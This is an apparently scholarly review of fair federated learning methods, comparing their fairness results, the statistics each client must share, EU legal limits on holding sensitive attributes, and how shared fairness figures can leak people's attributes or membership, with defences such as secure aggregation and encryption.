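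FedFACT's guarantees cover how quickly training converges and how much error comes from having limited data, but they don't ensure that gaps stay within the chosen limits for new people. On COMPAS, with both limits set to zero, the version that works during training still had a global gap of 4.1 points and a worst local gap of 7.3. Raising both limits to 4 points increased these gaps to 7.2 and 11.1, while accuracy rose from 61.2% to 62.4%. When data are scarce, lowering the limits therefore reduces the gaps but doesn't keep them within the limits.

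### A separate model for each client

*pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025) argues that clients need different models to be fair to their own customers. Suppose the correct decisions would approve 60% of men and 40% of women everywhere. A bank with 90 women and 10 men can reach demographic parity by approving 40% of both groups, which wrongly refuses two men, or 60% of both, which wrongly approves 18 women. It makes fewer mistakes at 40%. A bank with 90 men and 10 women makes fewer mistakes at 60%, so no single model suits both banks.

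Their method, pFedFair, trains a shared model f for accuracy and a personal model fᵢ for each of the m clients. It minimises

(1/m) Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(f) + λ · L_fair,ᵢ(fᵢ) + (λγ/2) · ‖fᵢ − f‖² ]

Lᵢ is the ordinary loss at client i, and L_fair,ᵢ adds a penalty for that client's local gap. The last term keeps the personal model close to the shared one, so that clients still learn from each other's data.

Lei and colleagues divided Adult and COMPAS among five clients, one of which had a different majority group from the rest. The table shows results for that client. Their gap measure adds the difference in approval rates to the difference in refusal rates, so it is twice the demographic parity gap.

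| Training for the unusual client | Adult: accuracy, gap measure | COMPAS: accuracy, gap measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with a fairness penalty | 81.9%, 0.037 | 63.0%, 0.045 |
| FedAvg with the same penalty | 81.9%, 0.104 | 63.8%, 0.155 |
| pFedFair | 84.7%, 0.031 | 65.4%, 0.051 |

On Adult, joining an ordinary fair federation made this client's model less fair and no more accurate. With pFedFair, the client's model became more accurate, and its fairness gap was about the same as when the client trained alone. Lei and colleagues didn't test pFedFair against FairFed or FedFB.

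### Clients with conflicting biases

Clients may also need different biases corrected. One hospital's data might disadvantage women, while another's disadvantages an ethnic minority. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2026) introduces twelve datasets to test such cases. In some, clients are biased on different attributes, such as sex and race, and in others they are biased against different groups within one attribute.

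One dataset contains census records from 51 clients, the 50 US states and Puerto Rico. Heilmann and colleagues removed records until every client had a demographic parity gap of more than 9 points. The gap was larger for sex in 22 clients and larger for race in 29. They then compared shared models with models trained on each client's data alone.

With plain FedAvg, most states had larger gaps for both sex and race than under local training. Heilmann and colleagues also tried local reweighting and PUFFLE, a method that adds a fairness penalty during training, and set both to correct for sex. Both methods reduced the sex gap in every state. In most states, the race gap was smaller than with FedAvg but still larger than under local training. Only a few states, such as Alaska and Vermont, improved on both gaps.

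Experiments on a second census dataset kept five racial groups separate. After federated training, the group with the largest gap was more often one of the smallest, either Alaska Natives and American Indians or people in the "other" category. Correcting for sex made the "other" category the group with the largest gap more often. Some of the gaps may be due to chance, because a state may have very few people in these groups.

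Heilmann and colleagues didn't test FairFed or FedFB. Both methods rely on global statistics for the specified protected groups, so neither has a safeguard against this problem. Heilmann and colleagues also cite an earlier client-level study, *Benefits of the Federation?* (Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2025), as evidence that a shared model can be both less fair and less accurate than a client's own, which is relevant to whether clients should join at all.

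### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

The comparisons of FairFed, FedFB, FedFaiREE, FedFACT and pFedFair all rely heavily on Adult and COMPAS. COMPAS has only 7,214 records, and FedFACT divided it between two clients so that each would have enough records to measure a local gap. Adult is larger, but random splits can leave most of it with one client. In an example from Ezzeldin and colleagues with α = 0.1, one of five clients has 83% of the records, and more than 99% of that client's records are for people in the same group.

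A more serious problem is that researchers usually create these splits by assigning members of each group to clients at random. The creditworthy women at each client are then a random sample of all creditworthy women, so any shared model should have the same true positive rate for women at every client, apart from chance. The same holds for men. Local and global EODs should therefore match, even if one client is 90% women and another 90% men. Such a split can't reproduce the college example, where each department was fair but the college was not.

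This matters especially for FairFed, which sets its weights by the mismatch between local and global EODs. In these splits, the mismatch is mostly noise and tends to be largest at clients with few members of one group. FairFed's gains on Adult may therefore come from giving more weight to clients that have enough people in both groups to debias their models well. The census test, where FairFed cut the EOD by only about a fifth, is better evidence of how well its weighting rule works.

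Most of the tests also reduce people to two groups. Zeng and colleagues point out that FairFed can handle only one sensitive attribute with two values. Its census test put everyone who wasn't white into one group. In Heilmann and colleagues' five-group census data, the group with the largest gap was African-American in 9 places, Asian in 2, Alaska Native or American Indian in 16, and "other" in 24. Combining the non-white groups would hide these differences.

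Heilmann and colleagues' datasets have more clients, up to 150, and more varied biases. But the researchers created many of those biases by deleting records or changing labels, and they warn that the altered data no longer represent the real populations. The datasets can show that a method fails under conflicting biases, but not how often such conflicts occur in real federations.

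## What must each client know and send?

Besides its model, a client may have to send anything from four noisy counts, sent once, to several hundred numbers after every training step. It must also know which group each person in its training data belongs to. Most of these methods need only totals across clients, so secure aggregation could hide each client's own numbers. In several published designs, however, clients send them openly.

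Three other methods require clients to send more detailed or more frequent reports than FedFB or FairFed do. *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces AgnosticFair, which is designed to keep a model fair when future applicants differ from past ones. *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) introduces FedMinMax, which reduces the loss of whichever group the model serves worst. *FedFair* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) limits the difference in loss between two groups and is unrelated to FairFed.

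The table assumes two groups and two labels. It shows FedFB and FedGFT in their demographic parity versions.

| Method | What a client sends besides its model | Split by group and label | How often | What the server sees | Protection in the published design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global reweighting | Counts of examples | One count per subgroup | Once | Each client's noisy counts | Differential privacy |
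| FedFB | Counts, then fairness quantity F | One count per subgroup; F combines all four | Counts once, F every round | Total F | Secure aggregation for F, nothing specified for the counts |
| FairFed | Counts, then EOD contribution, accuracy, mismatch and weight | Counts by group for positive labels only; the rest not split | Counts once, the rest every round | Totals | Secure aggregation |
| FedGFT | Counts, then contribution to the global gap | Counts by group; the contribution combines both groups | Counts once, contribution every round | Needs only totals | A secure sum would be enough |
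| AgnosticFair | Three sums for each of 200 reference points, and a fairness vector | One set of sums and the vector compare the groups | Every step | Each client's values | None |
| FedMinMax | Counts, then average losses | One of each per group | Counts once, losses every gradient step | Each client's values | None |
| FedFair | Loss gap between groups, and the gap's gradient | Difference between groups for one label | Every gradient step | Each client's values | None |

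### AgnosticFair: a report on every region of the data

A bank may train a model on one mix of applicants and use it on another. AgnosticFair prepares for this by training the model against an imaginary adversary that weights the examples to make the model's loss as large as possible. The model must do well and stay fair under those weights.

The adversary can't choose every weight freely. Du and colleagues place reference points b₁, b₂ and so on among the data, and give a record x the weight

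v(x) = Σₘ αₘ · Kₘ(x), where Kₘ(x) = exp(−‖bₘ − x‖² / 2σ²)

Kₘ(x) is close to 1 if the record is near point m and close to 0 if it is far away, so raising αₘ makes all the records around that point count for more. The weights must average 1. The fairness condition uses the same weights:

| (1/n) Σ (s − s̄) · v(x) · d(x) | ≤ τ

Here s is 1 for men and 0 for women, s̄ is its average across the federation, and d(x) is the record's distance from the model's decision boundary. The condition stops men from being systematically further onto the approved side of that boundary than women, which approximates demographic parity.

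The server plays the adversary. To choose the α values, it needs three sums from each client for every reference point:

- **Σ Kₘ(x) · loss(x)** measures how badly the model does near the point.
- **Σ Kₘ(x)** measures how many of the client's records are near it.
- **Σ Kₘ(x) · (s − s̄) · d(x)** measures how much the model favours men or women near it.

FedFB's server chooses one coefficient per group, so one total per round is enough, while AgnosticFair's server chooses one for each of 200 regions and needs a report on each. AgnosticFair's clients also send a vector with one number per model parameter. The server adds up these vectors and returns the sum so that clients can train against the global fairness condition. For a model with 40 parameters, that makes 640 numbers per step.

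The second set of sums is a coarse summary of the client's data. It doesn't depend on the model, so clients could send it once, but in the published algorithm they upload it at every step. All of these quantities are sums over clients, so secure aggregation would work for them too.

The reference points may also expose people's data. Du and colleagues chose them from the training data, and every client needs them to calculate its sums. If the points are actual records, a real federation would have to show some people's records to all its clients. Synthetic points would avoid this.

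The detail of the reports clients send in AgnosticFair is a stronger reason for privacy concern than their frequency. Zeng and colleagues consider the method nearly as revealing as pooling the data because it exchanges information after every local update, but in the published algorithm each client solves its whole local training problem before reporting.

### FedMinMax: a report after every gradient step

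FedMinMax doesn't try to make two rates equal. It looks for the model whose worst-served group has the lowest possible loss:

minimise over models, maximise over μ: Σₐ μₐ · rₐ

Here rₐ is the average loss for group a, and the μ values are weights that add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Papadaki and colleagues prefer this goal because a method can equalise losses by making the model worse for the better-served group.

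Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends out the model and an example weight for each group, μₐ divided by the group's share of the data.
2. Each client takes one gradient step, using all its data and these weights.
3. Each client returns its model and its average loss for each group.
4. The server averages the models and raises μ for groups with higher losses.

Suppose women and men each make up half the data, both μ values are 0.5, and the losses are 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men. With a step size of 0.1, the server adds 0.06 to the women's μ and 0.04 to the men's, then subtracts 0.05 from each so that the two values still add up to 1. The new values are 0.51 and 0.49, and the example weights become 1.02 and 0.98.

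The server also needs each client's group counts to average the losses correctly. If one client has 10 women with an average loss of 0.9 and another has 90 women with an average of 0.5, the overall loss for women is 0.54, not the unweighted average of 0.7. Each client could instead multiply its loss by its share of the group and send the result through secure aggregation, but in the published algorithm clients send their losses openly.

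Clients report so often because they take only one gradient step per round. Averaging their models after one step gives the same result as taking one step on the pooled data. Papadaki and colleagues prove that FedMinMax therefore produces exactly the same model as its centralised version. This equivalence would fail if clients took many steps between reports, as they do in FedAvg.

Sharing statistics about whole groups helps. Papadaki and colleagues compared FedMinMax with a variant that gives each group at each client its own weight μ. With 40 similar clients, the worst group's loss on the image dataset CIFAR-10 was 0.351 with FedMinMax and 0.381 with the variant, which based each weight on a much smaller sample.

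Clients can also report more detail than the table suggests. In the test on Adult, the four groups were combinations of sex and income, so clients reported a loss for each combination.

### FedFair: a gap and its gradient

In FedFair, each client calculates the average loss for women and for men who share one label, such as "creditworthy". The difference between these two averages is the client's gap, Dₖ. The server averages the gaps, counting every client equally, and adjusts two penalty coefficients to keep that average within a limit.

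Averaging reduces chance errors. If sampling error gives each client's gap a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 50 clients has a standard deviation of 0.014. For a limit of ε, Chu and colleagues' theorem then gives at least a 92% probability that the true gap is below ε + 0.05. The proof treats the model as independent of the records used to measure the gap, but training uses those records, so the true probability may be lower.

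The theorem also assumes that all clients' data come from one distribution. If they don't, averaging local gaps can miss the global gap completely, as in the college example. Chu and colleagues met this assumption in their experiments by dividing each dataset evenly at random among 10 to 50 clients. The table shows accuracy and the equal opportunity gap in points for logistic regression. The Drug dataset covers drug use, with race as the sensitive attribute.

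| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83%, 17 | 68%, 21 | 73%, 12 |
| A separate limit on each client's gap | 84%, 14 | 69%, 21 | 72%, 10 |
| AgnosticFair | 72%, 17 | 68%, 12 | 73%, 12 |
| FedFair | 83%, 3 | 67%, 5 | 72%, 7 |

FedFair reduced the gap on all three datasets and lost little accuracy. AgnosticFair, which needs far more detailed reports from clients, was no fairer than FedAvg on two of them, but it targets demographic parity and these tests measured equal opportunity. The COMPAS and Drug test sets had only 478 and 285 records, so small differences on them are weak evidence.

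In FedFair, the server directly sees each client's Dₖ, which is a statistic of that client's data. If Dₖ is positive, the model has a higher loss for women than for men at that client. Chu and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that FedFair's messages reveal nothing about the distribution of a client's data. They criticise AgnosticFair for leaking every client's data distribution.

The gradient of Dₖ contains far more data than the gap itself because it has one number for each model parameter, showing how changing that parameter would change the gap. Clients send it separately from the gradient of their ordinary loss, but the server only uses a weighted sum of the two. Clients already receive the penalty coefficients, so they could compute this sum themselves and send only the result.

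### How many numbers over 100 rounds

The next table counts what one client sends besides its total number of examples and its model (or, in FedFair, the ordinary gradient it sends instead of the model). The counts are for an example with two groups, a model with 40 parameters, 200 reference points for AgnosticFair, and a client that takes part in every round.

| Method | Before training | Each round | Total after 100 rounds |
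|---|---|---|---|
| Global reweighting | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| FedGFT | 2 | 1 | 102 |
| FedFB | 4 | 1 | 104 |
| FedMinMax | 2 | 2 | 202 |
| FairFed | 2 | 4 | 402 |
| FedFair | 0 | 41 | 4,100 |
| AgnosticFair | 2 | 640 | 64,002 |

Per-round counts understate how much FedMinMax and FedFair clients send, because each of their rounds contains only one gradient step. If a FedAvg client takes 50 steps per round, it takes 5,000 steps in 100 rounds. A FedMinMax client that needed as many steps would take 5,000 rounds and send 10,002 numbers. FedFair may need even more steps, since Chu and colleagues lowered its step size every 20,000 steps.

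FairFed uses more numbers than FedMinMax (402 against 202), but that doesn't necessarily make it less private, because its server sees only totals across clients, while FedMinMax's server sees each client's numbers. One of FairFed's four numbers per round, the client's weight, is also redundant when every client takes part, because the server already knows that the weights add up to 1.

### Does FairFed share less than FedFB?

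In the pseudocode in Zeng and colleagues' paper, the FedFB server needs only the total of F, which it gets through secure aggregation. This is inconsistent with Ezzeldin and colleagues' objection that FedFB clients must report the model's performance on each subgroup.

The appendix to the same paper also gives a different description, in which clients send the server their average loss for each subgroup and the server weights these losses by the subgroup counts. The server would then receive four losses from each client in every round, and would also need each client's four counts. The criticism applies to this description, and perhaps to an earlier version of FedFB, but not to the pseudocode.

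In FairFed's earlier version, clients also sent their values openly, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same protection.

| | FedFB | FairFed |
|---|---|---|
| Totals needed before training | Four subgroup counts | Two subgroup counts |
| Server sees each round, with secure aggregation | Total F | Global EOD, global accuracy, average mismatch |
| Server sees each round, without it | Four losses from each client | Local EOD and contribution from each client |

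With secure aggregation, FairFed needs fewer totals than FedFB at the start but more in every round. Without it, FairFed's reports are less detailed than FedFB's. So Ezzeldin and colleagues' claim holds when FedFB runs without secure aggregation but not when it runs with it. FedFB's equal opportunity version, which they used in their tests, needs three counts at the start instead of four.

With two groups, a secure computation could reduce what FedFB discloses to one bit per round, the sign of the total. This wouldn't work for FairFed, because its clients need the actual value of the global EOD.

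### What clients get back

Clients receive information too, because the server often passes totals, or numbers calculated from them, on to every client.

| Method | What clients receive besides the model |
|---|---|
| Global reweighting | One weight per subgroup |
| FedGFT | Group shares, then a multiple of the global gap every round |
| FedFB | Group sizes and label shares, then one coefficient per group every round |
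| FairFed | Two subgroup shares, then the global EOD, global accuracy and average mismatch every round |
| AgnosticFair | 200 coefficients and the global fairness vector every step |
| FedMinMax | One weight per group every step |
| FedFair | Two penalty coefficients every step |

Even when the weights are fixed, every client can use them to work out each subgroup's share of the federation's data. In the earlier example with 2,000 applicants, the weights for women were 1.75 for positive labels and 0.8125 for negative ones. If p is the overall share of positive labels, the shares of women with positive and negative labels are p/1.75 and (1 − p)/0.8125. These must add up to 1, so p = 0.35. The same calculation with the weights for women and men who have the same label shows that 25% of the applicants are women. In Abay and colleagues' version, added noise makes the results approximate.

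The adaptive methods also reveal how the model is performing. A change in FedFB's coefficients shows which group the current model favours, and FairFed sends clients the exact gap between groups. In a federation of two banks, each can work out the other's contribution by subtracting its own from a total.

### Permission to hold the sensitive attribute

All seven methods, like local debiasing, require each client to know the group of every person in its training data. A client may have no members of some group, as FedMinMax explicitly allows, but it still has to know that it has none.

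EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex. An amendment to the EU's AI Act has widened an exception for correcting bias. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

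The exception is now in Article 4a. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, explains that providers of high-risk AI systems may process special categories of data, exceptionally, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions include:

- other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose
- technical limits restrict any re-use of the data
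- security measures are state of the art
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The amendment extends this option to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, so a consortium that develops a loan model and a bank that uses it might both rely on the exception. The exception already applies, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the deadlines for many high-risk obligations have moved to 2027 and 2028.

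To comply with the deletion rule, a client using global reweighting could delete the attribute once it had attached a weight to each record. But each subgroup has its own weight, so the weight and label together would usually still identify the person's group. The client would therefore have to delete the weights after training too. FedFB and FairFed need the attribute until training ends. Setting separate thresholds for each group requires the attribute for every new applicant, which is harder to reconcile with deletion.

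### When clients don't know people's groups

Legal permission doesn't help a client that never collected the attribute. One option in that case is agnostic federated learning (AFL), which Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed in 2019. It works like FedMinMax but protects the worst-served client instead of the worst-served group. The server needs each client's average loss, and nobody needs to know a person's sex or race.

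Papadaki and colleagues prove under what conditions this also protects groups. AFL can change the mix of groups it trains on by reweighting clients, but only within the range of the clients' own mixes. Suppose one bank's customers are 90% women and another's are 10% women. AFL can train as if the share of women were anything from 10% to 90%. If the fairest model for the worst-served group requires a mix with 70% women, AFL can find it by giving the first bank 75% of the weight. If both banks' customers are 50% women, reweighting doesn't change the mix, so AFL can't help women specifically.

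The result holds for every possible mix if each group has at least one client with only members of that group. It also assumes that each group's data has the same distribution at every client. This assumption may fail for real banks, since one bank's female customers may be much richer than another's. A federation also lacks the information it would need to check whether its clients' mixes differ enough.

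Papadaki and colleagues' experiments with 40 clients fit the theory. AFL matched FedMinMax when each client had only one group, but generally did worse for the worst-served group when clients had several. AFL is therefore least useful when all clients have a similar mix of people, which is also when local debiasing would work best if clients knew people's groups.

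## What can be learned from the statistics that clients share?

The statistics that clients share for fairness can expose a person, a client or a small group. They expose a person if someone can work out that person's sex or race, or whether their record was in the training data. They expose a client if a rival learns the make-up of its patients or customers, even without identifying any of them. They expose a small group if they show something about most of its members, such as how many have a disease.

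A safeguard against one privacy risk may not protect against others. For example, secure aggregation hides each client's numbers from the server but still reveals their exact total, which is sometimes enough for an attack.

### Subtracting from a total

Suppose two hospitals train a model to predict a disease, and a positive label means that the patient has it. They add up their subgroup counts, as global reweighting and FedFB require, and both see the totals. Hospital A can then subtract its own counts from the totals to get Hospital B's.

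| | Women, positive | Women, negative | Men, positive | Men, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 400 | 600 | 900 |
| Hospital A | 60 | 240 | 300 | 400 |
| Hospital B, by subtraction | 40 | 160 | 300 | 500 |

Hospital A now knows that 20% of the women and 37.5% of the men in hospital B's data have the disease. Hospital B can do the same calculation for A. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because each hospital uses only the total and its own records. If there were a third hospital, A would learn only the combined counts of the other two. But any two hospitals that pooled their counts could work out the third's.

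The subtraction reveals information about hospital B as a whole, but not about any particular patient. Noise designed to protect patients does little to protect the hospital. If hospital B randomly changed each of its counts by two or three people, hospital A would still learn that B has about 300 men with the disease.

### Comparing totals before and after someone leaves

Now suppose one patient leaves hospital B and the hospitals count again. The total for women with the disease falls from 100 to 99, and the other totals stay the same. Anyone who sees both sets of totals and knows who left learns that this patient is a woman with the disease.

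A single fairness figure can reveal almost as much. If the model predicts the disease for 100 of the 500 women and 660 of the 1,500 men, the men's rate is 24 percentage points higher. The table shows how this gap changes when one person leaves the dataset and the model stays the same.

| Who leaves | New gap in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with a positive prediction | 24.160 | +0.160 |
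| Woman with a negative prediction | 23.960 | −0.040 |
| Man with a positive prediction | 23.963 | −0.037 |
| Man with a negative prediction | 24.029 | +0.029 |

All four changes are different, so the exact gap reveals both the patient's sex and the model's prediction. Rounding to a tenth of a point would hide every case except the first. But rounding works less well for small groups. If there were 20 women instead of 500, and four of them had positive predictions, the gap would move by 4.2 points when one of those four left. In general, one record can move the demographic parity gap by about 1 divided by the size of the smaller group, as Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*.

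The model changes between training rounds, so an observer would have to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the missing person. Subgroup counts lack this protection because they don't depend on the model.

Small groups are at risk even if nobody leaves. In FedMinMax, clients report the average loss for each group, and the average for a group of one is that person's own loss. If a hospital has four patients from a minority and all four have the disease, the counts reveal all four diagnoses. Larger groups can be harmed too. If an insurer learns that most of the 30 patients from one community have a disease, it may treat the whole community differently without knowing which patients are ill.

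Secure aggregation guarantees that the server learns nothing beyond the total in any single round, but it does not limit what the server can learn by comparing totals across rounds. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) points out that an honest-but-curious server may be able to reconstruct one client's model by combining totals from several rounds with records of who took part. In the simplest case, three hospitals take part in one round and only two of them in the next. For subgroup counts, the difference between the two totals is exactly the missing hospital's count if the data have not changed. For models, the difference is only an approximation, because each hospital's model changes between rounds.

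### Many answers about the same people

Some financial institutions don't let their model developers see customers' protected attributes. A compliance team holds the attributes, and the developers ask it how large each model's fairness gap is. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023) show in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* that the developers can work out the attributes from the answers.

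The developers can do this because the gap is a sum over people. In the hospital example, each positive prediction adds 1/1,500 to the gap if the patient is a man and subtracts 1/500 if the patient is a woman. Suppose the developers know each patient's prediction but not their sex. Each gap they receive then gives them an equation whose unknowns are the patients' sexes. If two models differ in their prediction for only one patient, the difference between their gaps shows that patient's sex. With about as many suitably different models as patients, the developers can solve the equations for everyone.

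They need far fewer answers if one group is small, because they only have to find its members. The number grows roughly in proportion to

N₀ · log(n / N₀)

where n is the number of people and N₀ is the size of the smallest group. Among 1,000 people, finding a minority of 10 takes about a fifth as many answers as finding a minority of 100. The smallest minorities are therefore the easiest to expose.

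Hamman and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, using only the records of Black and white people, about 10% of whom were Black. The developers asked for demographic parity gaps. The score in the table is the average of the percentages of Black people and of white people whose race the attack got right, so random guessing scores about 50%.

| People in the test data | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
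| 100 | 25 | 63% |
| 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100% |

The compliance team might not notice anything odd about the models. The 40 models for the smaller test averaged about 86% accuracy, close to the original model's.

Equal opportunity gaps expose only people with positive labels, because nobody else enters the calculation. Reporting only the size of the gap doesn't solve the problem, because the developers can still sort people into two groups, and if they know one person's race, they can label both groups. Adding enough noise to the answers worked, bringing the score back to about 50%.

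This attack needs only totals, so secure aggregation wouldn't stop it. But it depends on four assumptions, and usually only some of them hold in a federation.

| Assumption | In a federation |
|---|---|
| The answers are always about the same people | Usually true for hospitals and banks, rarely for phones |
| The answers are exact | True for FairFed, which sends clients the exact global EOD. With two groups, FedFB's coefficients show clients only which group has the higher rate |
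| The attacker knows each model's prediction for each person | Usually false, because clients keep their records |
| The attacker chooses the models | False if the server is honest-but-curious |

The attacker's main obstacle is that it lacks the records. A server that has never seen a hospital's records can't calculate the model's predictions for its patients, so it can't write down the equations. The number of answers is a smaller obstacle, since federations can train for hundreds of rounds. A malicious server could choose the models, but it would still lack the records.

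The risk is greater when one party has the records and another has the sensitive attributes. Hu and Lan attacked their own system of this kind in *Inference Attack and Defense on the Distributed Private Fair Machine Learning Framework*. During training, the party with the records repeatedly sends its model to a third party that holds the sensitive attributes. The third party answers only yes or no to whether the model is fair. After many answers, the party with the records can search for a way of dividing people into groups that fits every answer, so an attacker doesn't always need the exact fairness gaps.

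### What one fairness figure adds

An attacker who can already guess people's sensitive attributes fairly well may be able to improve those guesses with a single figure, the model's fairness. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who knows everything about the people in the training data except the sensitive attribute. The attacker also has the model's predictions for them and a separate sample of people whose sensitive attributes are known. The attacker uses that sample to learn to guess the missing attributes, then corrects the guesses to fit the model's known fairness.

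For example, suppose a model approves 100 people and refuses 100. The attacker guesses that 80 of the approved people and 50 of the refused people are men. If those guesses were right, the model would approve 62% of men and 29% of women. If the attacker then learns that the two rates are equal, the attacker can infer that at least 30 of the guesses are wrong, and changes the least certain ones to make the rates equal.

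The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for models that satisfied demographic parity almost exactly. The last two rows use census data from Texas. In the final column, the attacker did not know how fair the model was or by what measure, so the attacker estimated this from the separate sample.

| Data and attribute | First guess | Corrected, fairness known | Corrected, fairness estimated |
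|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 81.4% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Public health insurance, age group | 86.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Income, race | 71.5% | 76.4% | 75.4% |

Most of the attacker's success comes from the first guess, which uses no fairness information. The correction adds between 1.5 and 4.9 points, and withholding the fairness figure removes little of that gain. When the models satisfy equal opportunity instead, knowing this adds less than half a point, because equal opportunity applies only to people with positive labels, who are the minority.

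Ferry and colleagues argue that differential privacy can't stop the correction, because the correction relies on facts about whole groups. Hamman and colleagues could use noise to defend against their attack because it depends on the tiny changes that one person makes to the gap, which noise can hide. The correction, however, works even if the attacker knows the gap only roughly.

Knowing a model's fairness gap can also help an attacker infer whether a record was in the training data (membership inference). *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the server and clients follow the protocol but may share what they see. The attacker, who can obtain the target model's predictions, trains imitation models on synthetic data and compares how they respond to records they were and weren't trained on. Knowing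 the target's fairness gap lets the attacker make the imitations about as unfair as the target, so that they behave more like it.

Bendoukha and colleagues tried this on a classifier trained on Adult. The attack was right 63% of the time when the imitations' EOD was close to the target's, and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was far from it. The gain is 13 percentage points, although the paper describes it as around 20%. Matching the demographic parity gap helped somewhat less.

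The test used one classifier and one fairness figure, not a series of figures from successive rounds of federated training. It shows that a fairness figure can help an attacker, but not how much a working federation would leak. The method also can't imitate a target that is less fair than the synthetic data allow.

An attacker in a federation could combine the global gap with the shared model using only totals. To attack one client's model in the same way, the attacker would need that client's own gap and model.

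### When the server sees each person's message

Messages from individual people are much easier to exploit, as research on film recommendations shows. In a federated recommendation system, each client is usually one user. A method called F2MF tries to make recommendations equally good for men and women. Each user sends the server two numbers, one for each gender. The number is 1 for the user's own gender and 0 for the other, with random noise added to both. The server receives every user's pair, although it needs only the sums.

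Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this protection in *Privacy-Preserving Orthogonal Aggregation for Guaranteeing Gender Fairness in Federated Recommendation*. They calculated that F2MF's own rules limit the noise to a standard deviation of 0.07. A man might therefore send 1.05 and −0.03, which would still reveal his gender. They simulated the attack on 6,022 users of MovieLens, a film-rating dataset.

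| Standard deviation of the noise | Users whose gender the server inferred | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 6,022 | 99.90% |
| 0.2 | 6,020 | 99.83% |
| 0.8 | 474 | 96.62% |
| 1.0 | 286 | 94.41% |

The last two rows make the noise look safer than it is, because in this attack the server infers a user's gender only if the message would be very unlikely to come from the other gender. If the server instead picked the larger of the two numbers, it would be right for about 76% of all users even with a standard deviation of 1. If users added fresh noise in every round, the server could average each user's messages over ten rounds and be right for about 99%.

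The same noise would protect users much better if the server saw only the sum. With 6,022 users, individual noise of 0.07 adds up to a standard deviation of about 5.4 in the total. One person joining or leaving changes the total by only 1, so the noise would largely hide it.

Ding and colleagues' method uses secure aggregation. Each user sends a longer message that keeps men's and women's contributions separate when the server adds up the messages, and masks hide which group a user contributed to. Each group then gets its own average, so the majority's tastes don't outweigh the minority's. Across three datasets, the method improved recommendations by up to 8.25% for women and 6.36% for men.

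When the clients are hospitals, a message the server can read usually reveals information about the hospital more readily than about any individual patient. In FedMinMax, for example, the server receives each hospital's group counts directly, so it doesn't have to work them out by subtraction.

Aggregation weights can also be sensitive. Bendoukha and colleagues trained a shared model for 200 rounds with two clients, whose weights were fixed at 0.9 and 0.1. The model's confidence in its predictions was strongly related to whether a record came from the first client. The model responded to the second client's records almost as it did to records outside its training data. A server with access to the weights can therefore identify which client's data would be the best target for membership inference.

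FairFed creates an awkward incentive because a client gains influence by resembling the whole federation, but the more weight its model gets, the more exposed its records may be. The current version of FairFed hides individual weights from the server, whereas in FedAvg anyone who knows how many records each client has can work out the weights.

### Encrypting the gaps and weights

Bendoukha and colleagues' defence is an encrypted version of FairFed. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets the server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A round has four steps:

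1. Each client trains the model, measures its local fairness gap, and encrypts both the model and the gap.
2. The server calculates the clients' weights and the weighted sum of their models, all in encrypted form.
3. A minimum number of clients cooperate to decrypt the weighted sum and the sum of the weights.
4. The clients divide the first by the second to get the new shared model.

The federation sets that minimum above the number of clients it thinks might collude. The server never sees a client's model, gap or weight. However, the paper's analysis treats the global gap as an unencrypted number in the server's calculation, so the defence doesn't hide it. A client could also give the server the decrypted model. Together they could then attack the shared model, even though every message stayed encrypted.

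FairFed's earlier exponential formula is hard to calculate on encrypted numbers, so Bendoukha and colleagues instead multiply each client's share of the data by 1 − β × mismatch². This hardly penalises small mismatches. With β at 1, a mismatch of 0.1 multiplies a client's share by 0.99 instead of 0.90.

In the example of three banks with 50%, 30% and 20% of the records, the weights would be 0.503, 0.303 and 0.194. FedAvg would use 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the encrypted version would barely differ from ordinary averaging. Bendoukha and colleagues also used a β of 1 in their experiments, so any improvement in fairness may have come mostly from the clients' local debiasing with FairBatch and reweighting.

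Ten clients trained the models for 300 rounds. FairFace is a set of face photographs designed to be racially balanced. The table gives accuracy and EOD.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Very different clients (α = 0.1) | Similar clients (α = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 80.6%, −0.024 | 79.6%, 0.014 |
| COMPAS, sex | 66.1%, −0.053 | 64.8%, −0.035 |
| FairFace, race | 92.5%, 0.020 | 94.1%, 0.011 |

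Encryption added only about 5% to the total running time on Adult and COMPAS, and 2% on FairFace, where training itself takes longer.

Bendoukha and colleagues compare their Adult and COMPAS results with those in the original FairFed paper, and conclude that encryption slightly reduces accuracy and has little effect on fairness. But they measured fairness by race on Adult and by sex on COMPAS, the reverse of the original paper, whose main tests had five clients. Running the same federation with and without encryption would show the effect of encryption more clearly.

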